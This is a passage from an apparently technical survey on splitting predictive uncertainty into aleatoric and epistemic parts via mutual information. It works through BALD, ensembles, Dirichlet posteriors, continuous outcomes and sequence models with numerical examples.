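where D stands for the training data. The first term is H(p̄) and the second is the average of H(p_θ), both at input x, and one posterior serves for every candidate. The score is high where the mixture is uncertain but the individual settings are confident, which happens when they disagree, so they named the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

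They compared BALD with an older rule, maximum entropy sampling, which uses only H(p̄). That rule suits problems where the noise is the same everywhere, because BALD's second term is then constant. In classification, it can keep selecting points near the boundary between classes, where the outcome is noisy and another label provides little information. Maximum entropy sampling gives equal scores to the two pairs of models with the same even mixture, while BALD gives a positive score only to the pair that disagrees.

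Yarin Gal and colleagues extended BALD to deep networks in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017). They sample parameters with dropout, which switches off random units on each pass, and compute the entropy form from the resulting predictions. As the number of samples grows, the estimate approaches the mutual information under the dropout distribution, which only approximates the posterior.

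So far the quantity has been a score for choosing data. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) arrived at it by separating two kinds of uncertainty in the predictions of neural networks that have random hidden inputs as well as uncertain weights. They took the entropy of the prediction as the total uncertainty. Fixing the weights leaves only the randomness of the outcome, so they took the average entropy under fixed weights as the aleatoric part and defined the epistemic part as the difference.

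They applied MacKay's framework only afterwards, and it led to the same expression, so the most informative input is the one with the highest epistemic uncertainty. An earlier paper on the same networks, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), also describes the decomposition as arising naturally from active learning.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, applied the same interpretation to classifiers in order to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network confidently misclassify them. They argue that predictive entropy is unsatisfactory for this purpose because it is also high for ambiguous images, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Mutual information stays low for such images because the plausible parameter settings all give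 nearly the same uncertain prediction.

The upper bound on the epistemic term also limits this alarm. If an attack drives the mixture to 0.99 on a wrong label, the mixture's entropy is 0.056, so the mutual information cannot exceed 0.056. Smith and Gal point out that attacks tend to lower the entropy as a side effect of raising one label's probability.

All these papers work with entropies. Wimmer and colleagues write the mutual information both as a difference of entropies and as the average KL(p_θ‖p̄), but question whether it is a suitable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial models, call the average KL the epistemic part. A parameter setting adds much to this average only if it is plausible and predicts something far from the mixture, so they search for settings with both properties. The entropy form does not show how much each setting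 contributes.

Wimmer and colleagues also observe that the purpose had changed. Houlsby and colleagues wanted to reduce uncertainty about θ, while the later work uses the same number to describe uncertainty about Y. The two values are equal by symmetry, but this does not establish which one a user needs or whether a high BALD score means that more data will reduce the error. The undated note *Decompositions into “Unexplained” and “Explained” Uncertainty* instead calls the epistemic term the "explained" part, because it is the share of the uncertainty about the label that knowing θ would explain.

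### When the forms give different numbers

The proof used two facts about the averaged prediction. It was the plain weighted average of the predictions p_θ, and the same weights appeared in every term. Software can break either condition without any warning. If a user puts some other prediction q into the entropy form, the result is

H(q) − E_θ[H(p_θ)] = E_θ[KL(p_θ‖p̄)] + [H(q) − H(p̄)]

and the error is the difference between the two entropies. It can have either sign. Putting q into the divergence form causes a different error, KL(p̄‖q), which is never negative.

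A common source of such a q is temperature scaling, which corrects predictions that are too confident or too cautious. It divides the logits, the raw scores fed to the softmax function, by a number T that the user tunes on held-out data. A T below 1 sharpens the prediction, and one above 1 flattens it. If two equally weighted models give "cat" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65, their mixture gives 0.6, and scaling the mixture with T = 0.5 gives 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.692.

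| Prediction used | Its entropy | Average entropy of the models | Difference | Average KL divergence from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture, 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Mixture, then sharpened, 0.692 | 0.617 | 0.668 | −0.051 | 0.024 |
| Models sharpened, then averaged, 0.687 | 0.621 | 0.603 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

In the middle row, subtracting entropies gives an epistemic uncertainty of −0.051, but mutual information can't be negative. The average divergence from the sharpened prediction is 0.024, mostly because sharpening moved the prediction away from the mixture. The two models' average divergence from their true mixture is only 0.005. The negative result is easy to recognize as a mistake, but flattening can produce a less obvious one. Flattening the mixture with T = 2 changes 0.6 to 0.551, and the subtraction then gives 0.020, which looks reasonable but is about four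 times too large.

The bottom row applies the same temperature to each model before averaging. The two forms are equal again because the final prediction is the plain average of the predictions whose entropies go into the other term. Their shared value is different because the scaling pushed the models' predictions further apart.

Heiss and colleagues call the two orders pool-then-calibrate and calibrate-then-pool, and argue that neither balances the two kinds of uncertainty. Scaling the pooled prediction raises or lowers both kinds together, and scaling each model mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. Their own method uses a single temperature for all models and a second constant that scales the distance of each model's logits from the average logits. It then converts the adjusted logits to probabilities and averages those, so the identity holds for the adjusted models.

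Setting the second constant to zero gives every model the average logits. The final prediction is then the softmax of those logits, and the adjusted models' epistemic term is zero because the models no longer differ. Subtracting the original models' average entropy from the entropy of this prediction gives a different number. For example, if two models give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, averaging their logits gives 0.909, with an entropy of 0.306. The original models' average entropy is 0.375, so the difference is −0.069. Their true epistemic term, computed from their average probability of 0.745, is 0.193.

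Mismatched weights cause the same problem. Suppose two models are weighted 0.9 and 0.1 because the first performs better on held-out data. The first gives "cat" probability 0.95 and the second gives it 0.5, so the weighted mixture is 0.905 and its entropy is 0.314. If the code for the aleatoric term takes an unweighted mean, it returns 0.446, and the epistemic term is −0.132. With the weights 0.9 and 0.1 in both places, the aleatoric term is 0.248 and the epistemic term is 0.066.

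## Computing the terms from a posterior or an ensemble

Both terms require an average over the posterior, which is usually hard to compute. An exact formula exists when the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution. For a neural network, practitioners average over a few trained models instead, so the result depends on how many models they use and which parameter settings those models represent.

### When the posterior has a formula

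If a forecaster considers every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible for a coin's probability of heads, her belief is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule updates it to Beta(1 + h, 1 + t), so the two parameters behave like counts. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to K labels, with a positive parameter α_k for each label. If α₀ is the sum of these parameters, the averaged prediction gives label k probability α_k/α₀, and the total uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities.

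The aleatoric term requires the average of p ln p for each label's probability p. *Distribution of Mutual Information* obtains it by noting that p ln p is the derivative of p^β with respect to β at β = 1. The average of p^β under a Dirichlet distribution is a known ratio of gamma functions, and differentiating it gives

E[p_k ln p_k] = (α_k/α₀) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Summing over labels and changing the sign gives

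aleatoric term = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ (α_k/α₀) ψ(α_k + 1)

For positive whole numbers a < b, ψ(b) − ψ(a) = 1/a + 1/(a + 1) + … + 1/(b − 1). The aleatoric term for Beta(1,1) is therefore ψ(3) − ψ(2) = 1/2, and subtracting it from the total of 0.693 leaves an epistemic term of 0.193.

| Posterior | Flips seen | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | 1/(2α₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | None | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.250 |
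| Beta(5,5) | 4 heads, 4 tails | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Beta(50,50) | 49 heads, 49 tails | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The total stays the same because all three mixtures give heads probability 0.5. As the flips accumulate, the epistemic term shrinks and the aleatoric term rises towards the entropy of a fair coin.

Some neural networks output the α_k directly, so one forward pass is enough to compute both terms. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) derives the closed form for these Dirichlet networks. The epistemic term depends heavily on the overall size of the α_k, since doubling all of them roughly halves it but leaves the mixture unchanged. Gillis and Trappenberg list the difficulty of calibrating this scale as a known weakness of such networks.

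### Why the epistemic term falls as 1/(2n)

For large z, ψ(z + 1) is close to ln z + 1/(2z). Putting this into the formula cancels all the logarithms and leaves

epistemic term ≈ Σ (α_k/α₀) × 1/(2α_k) − 1/(2α₀) = (K − 1)/(2α₀)

Each observation adds one to α₀, so after n observations the epistemic term is about (K − 1)/(2n), or 1/(2n) for two labels. This approximation does not depend on the labels' frequencies, so after 100 flips a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has nearly the same epistemic term as a fair coin.

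Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a similar result for classifiers with parameters. For large n,

epistemic term ≈ (1/2n) Σ s_k²/p_k

where p_k is the true probability of label k for the input and s_k²/n is approximately the variance of the model's prediction for that label. For a simple table of label frequencies, s_k² = p_k(1 − p_k), and the sum is K − 1 as before. With two labels, the formula is the variance of the prediction divided by 2p(1 − p). A variance of 0.001 therefore gives an epistemic term of 0.002 when the true probability is 0.5, but 0.011 when it is 0.95.

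The theorem assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true process, that the data can eventually single out that setting, and that the prior does not exclude it. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. The rate also depends on the settings forming a continuous range. If a coin's probability of heads can only be 0.5 or 0.8, the weight on the wrong value shrinks exponentially with the number of flips, and so does the epistemic term.

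### From M predictions to three numbers

Without a formula for the posterior, the calculation starts from M models' predictions for one input:

1. Convert each model's output to probabilities, including any recalibration of the separate models.
2. Average the M probabilities for each label to get the mixture p̄.
3. Compute the entropy of p̄, which is the total uncertainty.
4. Compute the entropy of each model's prediction and average the M results to get the aleatoric term.
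5. Subtract the aleatoric term from the total to get the epistemic term.
6. Compute each model's KL divergence from p̄ and check that the average matches the result of step 5.

Steps 2 to 5 are the usual estimator of the BALD score for classification, as in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023). The code can sum over every label, so it only needs to sample the parameters. When the outcomes can't all be listed, as with generated sentences, they need to be sampled too. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Variance-Gated Ensembles* that, with M models and K labels, the computation grows as M × K, but as M² × K for measures that compare every pair of models.

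Step 6 usually exposes a rescaled mixture or inconsistent weights, the two mistakes that make the forms disagree.

Probabilities near zero need some care. The product p ln p tends to zero as p does, but a computer evaluating 0 × ln 0 returns "not a number", which then spreads through the whole sum. Code can skip these labels, or it can work with logarithms throughout. *Position* (2026) writes the mixture in the second way:

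ln p̄(y) = ln Σ exp(ln w_m + ln p_m(y))

where w_m is the weight of model m. Software should take the largest exponent out of the sum before exponentiating. Suppose two equally weighted models give a label log probabilities of −1000 and −1001. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds both probabilities to zero, and the logarithm of their average is then minus infinity. Taking out −1000 gives the correct answer, −1000 + ln(1 + e⁻¹) − ln 2 = −1000.380.

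The subtraction in step 5 can also lose precision when the models nearly agree. Two models that predict 0.6000 and 0.6001 have an epistemic term of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but the entropies being subtracted are near 0.67, where single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The result may be zero or a tiny negative number. Double precision solves this, and so does the following approximation, which doesn't subtract entropies.

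### An approximation from variances

When the predictions are close to the mixture, the epistemic term is nearly a weighted sum of variances. For one label, let d be the difference between p_θ(k) and p̄(k). Expanding p_θ(k) ln[p_θ(k)/p̄(k)] in powers of d gives d + d²/(2p̄(k)) and then smaller terms. The average of d over the posterior is zero, which leaves

epistemic term ≈ Σ σ_k²/(2μ_k)

where μ_k is the mixture's probability for label k and σ_k² is the variance of the models' probabilities for it. In the three-model example the variance is 0.127 for either label, so "cat" contributes 0.127/1.2 = 0.106 and "dog" contributes 0.127/0.8 = 0.158. The sum is 0.264, against the exact 0.289.

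Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use each label's share as a separate score, because a single number can't distinguish uncertainty between two harmless diagnoses from uncertainty between a harmless diagnosis and a dangerous one. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease and tested the scores on a held-out part, with 30 sampled predictions per image. The system passed the most uncertain images to a human, and they measured how often it graded a dangerous case as safe among the images it kept. Ranking images by the scores for the dangerous grades lowered this risk, summarised over all referral rates, by 34.7 per cent compared with ranking by mutual information.

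The identity splits epistemic uncertainty exactly by label, giving 0.139 for "cat" and 0.151 for "dog" in the example. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximate scores because a rare label's exact share goes to zero as its average probability does, even when the models disagree about it as much as possible. Its approximate score can approach one half in that case.

This makes rare labels visible, but the scores may no longer add up to the mutual information. Suppose 99 models are certain of "safe" and one is certain of "dangerous". The mutual information is 0.056, but the scores add up to 0.500, almost all of it from the "dangerous" label. Here the scores are useful for ranking inputs but not for measuring expected loss.

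Toure and Stephens provide a warning sign for such cases. They divide the size of the next term in the expansion by the size of the score, which gives

ρ_k = |m₃| / (3μ_kσ_k²)

where m₃ is the average cubed deviation of the models' probabilities from μ_k. They treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. In the three-model example the ratios are 0.13 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", but in the example with 100 models the ratio for "dangerous" is about 33.

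The scores leave out the next term because it can make them negative and helps only when the predictions are close together. The three models' predictions are too far apart, so adding the term moves the estimate from 0.264 to 0.247, further from the exact value.

### Small ensembles report too little

The epistemic term of M equally weighted models is at most ln M, which follows from its Jensen–Shannon form. With K labels, it is also at most ln K. Five models that sort photographs into 1,000 categories therefore have an epistemic term of at most ln 5 = 1.609, even if the full posterior's is close to ln 1000 = 6.908. Deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because of training costs, according to Wimmer and colleagues.

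Small ensembles also underestimate the epistemic term on average when their estimates are far below the ceiling. Suppose half the posterior weight is on models certain of "cat" and half is on models certain of "dog". The true epistemic term is 0.693. Two models drawn at random agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value.

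| Number of models M | Average estimate | (1 − 1/M) × 0.693 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.624 |

The bias comes entirely from estimating the mixture. The aleatoric estimate averages M independent draws of H(p_θ), so it is unbiased for any M. The total estimate is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, which varies from one ensemble to the next. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected entropy of this average is below the entropy of the true mixture. The total and epistemic estimates are therefore too low by the same amount on average. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives the same reason for the bias in a related estimator.

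The variance approximation explains the factor 1 − 1/M. The epistemic term is approximately a weighted sum of variances, and the average squared deviation of M draws from their own mean has expected value 1 − 1/M times the true variance. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes this bias from the variance. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) applies the equivalent correction to ensembles whose members each make a yes-or-no forecast of an event. If a fraction p of M members forecast the event, it multiplies p(1 − p) by M/(M − 1).

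Toure and Stephens also divide by the number of samples minus one. For the three models this gives 0.396, which estimates the epistemic term of the posterior that the models came from, while 0.264 approximates the epistemic term of the three models themselves. With 30 samples, the two values would differ by only about 3 per cent.

Multiplying the epistemic estimate itself by M/(M − 1) corrects it only approximately. In the example with certain models, the corrected estimate averages 0.693 for two models but 0.721 for five. It can also be impossibly large for a single input. Two models that are certain of different labels would get 1.386, twice the maximum for two labels. The correction doesn't change how one ensemble ranks inputs, since it multiplies every score by the same number. It matters when the user compares the epistemic term with a fixed penalty for abstaining, or compares ensembles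 of different sizes.

### Which parameter settings the models cover

All of this assumes that the models are independent draws from the posterior. In practice, neural networks come from procedures that take less computation and cover different sets of parameter settings.

The settings that fit the training data well form many regions, called modes, separated by settings that fit poorly. Models from the same mode tend to make similar predictions for new inputs, while models from different modes may not. Gillis and Trappenberg compare the methods largely on this basis.

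| Method | How it produces several predictions | Settings it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random units in one trained network on each pass | A narrow region around one mode |
| Laplace approximation | Fits a Gaussian distribution around one trained solution | One mode, and usually only the last layer's parameters |
| SWAG | Fits a Gaussian to the parameter values visited late in training | One mode |
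| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks from different random starts | Usually one setting in each of several modes |
| BatchEnsemble | Gives each member small multiplicative changes to shared weights | Nearly identical members |

A last-layer Laplace approximation treats the features computed by the earlier layers as known, so it cannot represent uncertainty about whether those features are right for an unfamiliar input. It can take little compute, though, because it needs no retraining, and Jain and Bates point out that its Gaussian distribution can supply the variances for their formula without sampling. Deep ensembles cover more modes of the posterior but multiply the training compute by the number of members.

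Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles highest overall, but note that their advantage narrows when researchers also calibrate the individual networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that explores the posterior much more faithfully, serves as a reference for small problems but requires too much computation to be practical for large networks.

### Searching for plausible models that disagree

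Even a perfect sampler can miss an important group of models. Suppose that models with 95 per cent of the posterior weight give "cat" probability 0.9, and the rest give it 0.1. The true epistemic term is 0.080. An ensemble of five random draws contains no models from the smaller group 77 per cent of the time, and its estimate is then zero. About 20 per cent of the time it contains exactly one, and the estimate is 0.248, three times the true value.

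"Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models" (QUAM), by Schweighofer and colleagues, searches for parameter settings that are plausible but whose predictions are far from the mixture. Most other methods look only for settings with a high posterior weight, so they can miss these. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that standard training makes the problem worse because it tends to find networks that rely on the same features of the input. An ensemble of such networks can agree on a new input even when other networks that explain the training data equally well predict something else.

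QUAM starts from a trained reference model and runs a separate search for each input. It chooses a label and adjusts the parameters to make the model predict that label for the input. A penalty applies if the training loss exceeds the reference model's by more than a small allowance, and the penalty grows during the search. QUAM normally repeats the search for every label, then combines the models found along the way, with weights that fall exponentially with their training loss.

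The models must be weighted because the search is designed to find models that disagree, so counting them all equally would exaggerate the disagreement. In the example above, a model that disagrees should count for 5 per cent however easily the search found it. The weights only approximate the posterior, and they depend on a temperature that the user must choose.

Schweighofer and colleagues compared QUAM with dropout, deep ensembles, a Laplace approximation and another sampling method on a small artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. QUAM came closest to the reference, while the other methods missed the epistemic uncertainty far from the boundary between the classes.

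The search has to run again for every new input, although the ImageNet experiments reduced the computation by changing only the last layer. Schweighofer and colleagues report that training one more ensemble member took more computation than running this last-layer version on two entire ImageNet test sets.

### What the spread among trained networks measures

The members of a deep ensemble usually differ only in their random seed, which determines their starting weights and the order of the training data. They are all trained on the same examples, so it is not obvious why their disagreement should measure uncertainty from limited data.

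Jain and Bates compare this disagreement with the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result would change with a different sample. They give each training example a random weight, refit the model, and repeat this many times. They then subtract the average entropy of the resulting predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. Under assumptions similar to those for the 1/(2n) result, they prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

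They then split the estimate into a seed part and a data part. The seed part is the average disagreement between networks trained on the same reweighted data with different seeds. The data part is the disagreement between reweightings that remains after averaging over seeds. They measured both parts on four classification tasks, along with the disagreement of an ordinary deep ensemble.

| Task | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part |
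|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 labels) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 labels) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 2 labels) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| AG News (articles, 4 labels) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Each ratio is the slope of a line fitted to the test inputs. The seed part was larger than the data part in every task, and the deep ensemble reproduced most of the seed part. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture the larger share of an estimate that is correct for large datasets.

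The slopes suggest that a deep ensemble recovers nearly 90 per cent of the full bootstrap estimate for CIFAR-10 but only about half for the small medical dataset, where limited data matter most. The true data parts are probably smaller than estimated, because averaging over a finite number of seeds leaves some seed noise in each average. This noise would add about 0.04 to the first ratio with 25 seeds and 0.10 to the ImageNet ratio with 10.

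These numbers make the theorem look like stronger support for deep ensembles than it is. The theorem covers exact maximum-likelihood fits in models whose best fit does not depend on a seed. It therefore does not explain the seed part, which dominates in the experiments.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives two cases in which the seed part is a poor guide. In the first, a hidden fair coin decides whether the label's probability at one input is 0.9 or 0.1, and the training examples contain no information about the coin. The epistemic term is 0.368, the same as for an ensemble of two models that predict 0.9 and 0.1. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks with log loss across many simulated versions of this problem. The ensembles' estimated epistemic term was 0.231 early in training and eventually fell to 0.00035.

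The networks trained correctly. The best single prediction under log loss is the mixture, 0.5, so every network learned to predict it and the disagreement disappeared. This applies to networks that train on many problems and learn to predict the mixture directly. An ensemble that trains on one dataset is closer to Young's second case, a linear model with more parameters than examples. Gradient descent fits the data exactly but never changes the parameters in directions that the data do not constrain, so the parameters keep their random starting values in those directions. Doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the data and the true epistemic uncertainty do not change. The variance is correct only if that scale matches the prior.

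Larger networks may also disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that averaging models in groups and then measuring disagreement between the groups misses the disagreement within each group. In the earlier example with models that are certain of "cat" or "dog", the full epistemic term is 0.693, but the disagreement between groups is 0.347 for pairs and only 0.053 for groups of ten. Kirsch suggests that wide networks behave like such groups because they average over many internal units.

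In Kirsch's experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks had lower mutual information but about the same accuracy. They were slightly better at recognising when images came from a different dataset, so the lower values did not worsen their ranking of unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch notes that the pattern could have other explanations. Whatever the cause, a mutual information of 0.05 from an ensemble of large networks may not mean the same as 0.05 from an ensemble of small ones.

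## Continuous outcomes and generated text

The calculations so far used a fixed list of labels. A river level can take any value in a range, and a translation can be any of a vast number of sentences. The total still splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic term in both cases. But for real-valued outcomes, only the epistemic term is independent of the unit of measurement, and for text, all three quantities become hard to compute.

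### Entropy for real-valued outcomes

A prediction for a real-valued outcome is a probability density, a curve whose area above any interval is the probability that the outcome falls there. Log loss is still −ln q(y), where q(y) is now the height of the curve at the outcome. A forecaster who believes p and announces it expects a loss of

h(p) = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy

which is the differential entropy of p. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) describes it as the natural measure of uncertainty under log loss.

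A density can be higher than 1, so both the loss and the entropy can be negative. A Gaussian with variance s² has differential entropy ½ ln(2πe s²). A forecast of a river's level in metres has an entropy of 1.419 if its standard deviation is one metre, and −0.884 if it is ten centimetres. The sign depends on the unit. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and adds ln 100 = 4.605 to the entropy, so the more precise forecast then has an entropy of 3.722.

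The epistemic term is the average of ln [p_θ(y)/p̄(y)], so it avoids both problems. A change of unit multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The term is also never negative, because the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 applies to densities as well as probabilities. *Uncertainty functionals revisited* (2026) makes the same point about Lindley's measure, the expected reduction in entropy from an experiment. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the entropy split and the variance split common in regression are both cases of one generalized law of total variance. A differential entropy is not a variance, however, because it can be negative.

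A forecaster who abstains when total uncertainty is too high must therefore change her limit when the unit changes. A limit of 2 nats for levels in metres becomes 6.605 nats for levels in centimetres, and if she leaves it at 2 she will abstain on different inputs. A limit on the epistemic term needs no adjustment.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose every plausible parameter setting predicts a Gaussian with the same noise variance s², but the settings disagree about its mean. If the posterior distribution of the mean is itself Gaussian, with variance τ², the mixture is a Gaussian with variance s² + τ². Subtracting the two entropies gives

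epistemic term = ½ ln(2πe(s² + τ²)) − ½ ln(2πe s²) = ½ ln(1 + τ²/s²)

With τ² = 1 square metre, the terms are as follows.

| Noise variance s² | Unit of the density | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | metres | 1.766 | 1.419 | 0.347 |
| 1 m² | centimetres | 6.371 | 6.024 | 0.347 |
| 0.01 m² | metres | 1.424 | −0.884 | 2.308 |

The settings disagree by the same amount in every row. Learning the right mean lowers the forecaster's expected log loss by only 0.347 nats when the noise is as large as the disagreement, but by 2.308 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of ten centimetres.

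With K labels, the epistemic term cannot exceed ln K, but with continuous outcomes it can grow without limit as the noise shrinks. For a finite ensemble of M equally weighted models, it still cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.609 nats for five models.

Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, tested how several uncertainty measures change with the posterior. They started with predicted means spread evenly between −1 and 1 and noise variances spread evenly between 1 and 2. Moving all the means up by 2 changed none of the measures. Raising the noise variances to between 2 and 3 lowered the epistemic measures under log loss, although the disagreement about the mean was the same. They would prefer an epistemic measure to stay constant here. The Gaussian formula gives a similar fall, from 0.100 to 0.063, if τ² = 1/3 and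 s² rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The fall makes sense if the measure is interpreted as expected regret, because knowing the mean reduces log loss by less when the noise is larger.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

The averaged prediction p̄ of a finite ensemble is rarely Gaussian, even when each model's prediction is. If model m predicts a Gaussian with mean μ_m and variance σ_m², the aleatoric term is the average of ½ ln(2πe σ_m²) over the models. The total is −∫ p̄ ln p̄, which has no closed form because p̄ is a sum of Gaussians, and the logarithm of that sum does not simplify to an easily averaged quadratic as it does for a single Gaussian.

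One shortcut is to replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same variance. This gives an upper bound on the mixture's entropy, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. The bound can be very loose. Suppose two equally weighted models predict means of −1 and 1, each with a noise variance of 0.01. The variance of the means is 1, so the shortcut gives an epistemic term of 2.308, as in the last row of the table. The true epistemic term is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because the two curves barely overlap.

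Fishkov and colleagues give a closed form for the average KL divergence between two randomly drawn models. This average is an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty, and for these two models it is 100 nats.

Sampling is more accurate. The average of −ln p̄(y) over values drawn from the mixture approaches the true entropy as the number of draws grows. With 1,000 draws in this example, the standard error is about 0.02, which is small compared with 0.693 but too large for ranking inputs whose epistemic terms are near 0.005.

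Active learning requires such a ranking over thousands of candidates. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) derives a score for ensembles in which each model predicts its own mixture of Gaussians. The score is meant for outcomes with several separate likely values, where the variance of the predicted means can miss disagreement between models. For example, one model might predict a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.01, while another predicts an even mixture of Gaussians at −1 and 1, each with variance 0.01. The two predictions have the same mean and variance, so the variance of the means is zero, but the epistemic term is about 0.4.

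Their score combines two known bounds on the entropy of a Gaussian mixture with weights π_i, means μ_i and covariance matrices C_i, for an outcome made up of d numbers:

lower bound = −Σ_i π_i ln Σ_j π_j N(μ_i; μ_j, C_i + C_j)

upper bound = Σ_i π_i [−ln π_i + ½ ln((2πe)^d |C_i|)]

Here N(μ_i; μ_j, C) is the density at μ_i of a Gaussian with mean μ_j and covariance C. The lower bound moves the average inside the logarithm, which cannot increase the result. The upper bound treats the components as if they did not overlap. Guilhoto and colleagues subtract the average of the separate models' upper bounds from the lower bound for the ensemble's mixture, so the result never exceeds the true epistemic term.

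For the two models at −1 and 1, the score is 0.540, against a true value of 0.693. The gap of 0.153 is (1 − ln 2)/2, and the score loses at least that much for each of the d numbers in the outcome. With M equally weighted models, it cannot exceed ln M − 0.153d. Guilhoto and colleagues used ensembles of eight models, and two of their three benchmarks had outcomes of 16 and 20 numbers. On those two, the score is always negative, at most −0.375 and −0.989. The bound is true but uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

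The score can still rank inputs well, because the loss of 0.153 per number is the same for every input. In the benchmark with 20 outputs, five linked particles each move between two wells, and the model predicts their positions at four later times. After 1,100 labels, the average test log loss was 71 with inputs chosen by the score, 122 with inputs chosen by the variance of the means, and 518 with random inputs. On the other two benchmarks, a method that spreads its choices evenly over the network's internal features did about as well as the score. All three benchmarks are synthetic.

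Guilhoto and colleagues also prove that the epistemic term goes to zero as data accumulate if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to values that do so. They need an extra assumption to show that the aleatoric term converges to the true entropy, because two densities can give nearly the same probabilities but have very different differential entropies. For example, moving a probability of 0.001 onto an interval of width e^−10000 lowers the entropy by about 10 nats.

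### A whole text as one outcome

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so no computer can sum over all of them. The chain rule breaks the sum into one term per token:

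I(Y;θ) = Σ_t E[I(Y_t;θ | y_<t)]

Here Y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the text before it, and the average is over y_<t drawn from the mixture. Entropy has a chain rule of the same form. Both rules require updating the models' weights after each token with Bayes' rule, which scales each model's weight in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

Suppose one model always writes "a", another always writes "b", and the two are equally plausible. The first token shows which model is right, so it carries ln 2 = 0.693 nats about θ. Later tokens add nothing because that model now has all the weight, so the epistemic term is ln 2 however long the text is. If the weights are not updated and stay at one half, every token appears to carry ln 2, and the sum over ten tokens is 6.931 nats, ten times the maximum possible with two models.

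The error is smaller when the models are less extreme. The last two columns of the next table are for two models that write "a" with probability 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, at every position.

| Tokens | Only "a" or only "b", updated weights | Same, fixed weights | 0.9 and 0.1, updated weights | Same, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.514 | 0.736 |
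| 3 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 0.598 | 1.104 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 6.931 | 0.691 | 3.681 |

Using fixed weights amounts to choosing one of the models at random again for every token. The sum would be correct for a text generated that way, but such a text could be "abba", which neither model would ever generate.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, distinguish these two ways of combining an ensemble and note that only the average over whole texts matches the sequence-level measure. But averaging token by token gave slightly better results in their translation and speech recognition experiments. On difficult speech recordings, it got 11.3 per cent of words wrong, against 12.6 per cent for the other method. Generating text with fixed weights may therefore be reasonable, but users should not interpret the resulting sum as information about which model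 is right.

### Why sequence models led to reverse mutual information

The epistemic term averages KL(p_θ‖p̄), where the outcomes are drawn from p_θ. Estimating it directly therefore means generating texts from each model separately. This would add a lot of computation, since a translation system normally generates only from the combined ensemble. Malinin and Gales considered averaging the token-level mutual information along the texts that the ensemble already produces. They point out that this average does not approach the true value even with unlimited samples, because the beginning of each text comes from the mixture while each model keeps its original weight.

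They therefore reversed the divergence and used the average of KL(p̄‖p_θ), which they named reverse mutual information. The texts come from the mixture, and each model only has to score them. The estimate requires no extra generation and approaches the exact reverse mutual information as the number of texts grows, though this is a different quantity from the average of KL(p_θ‖p̄).
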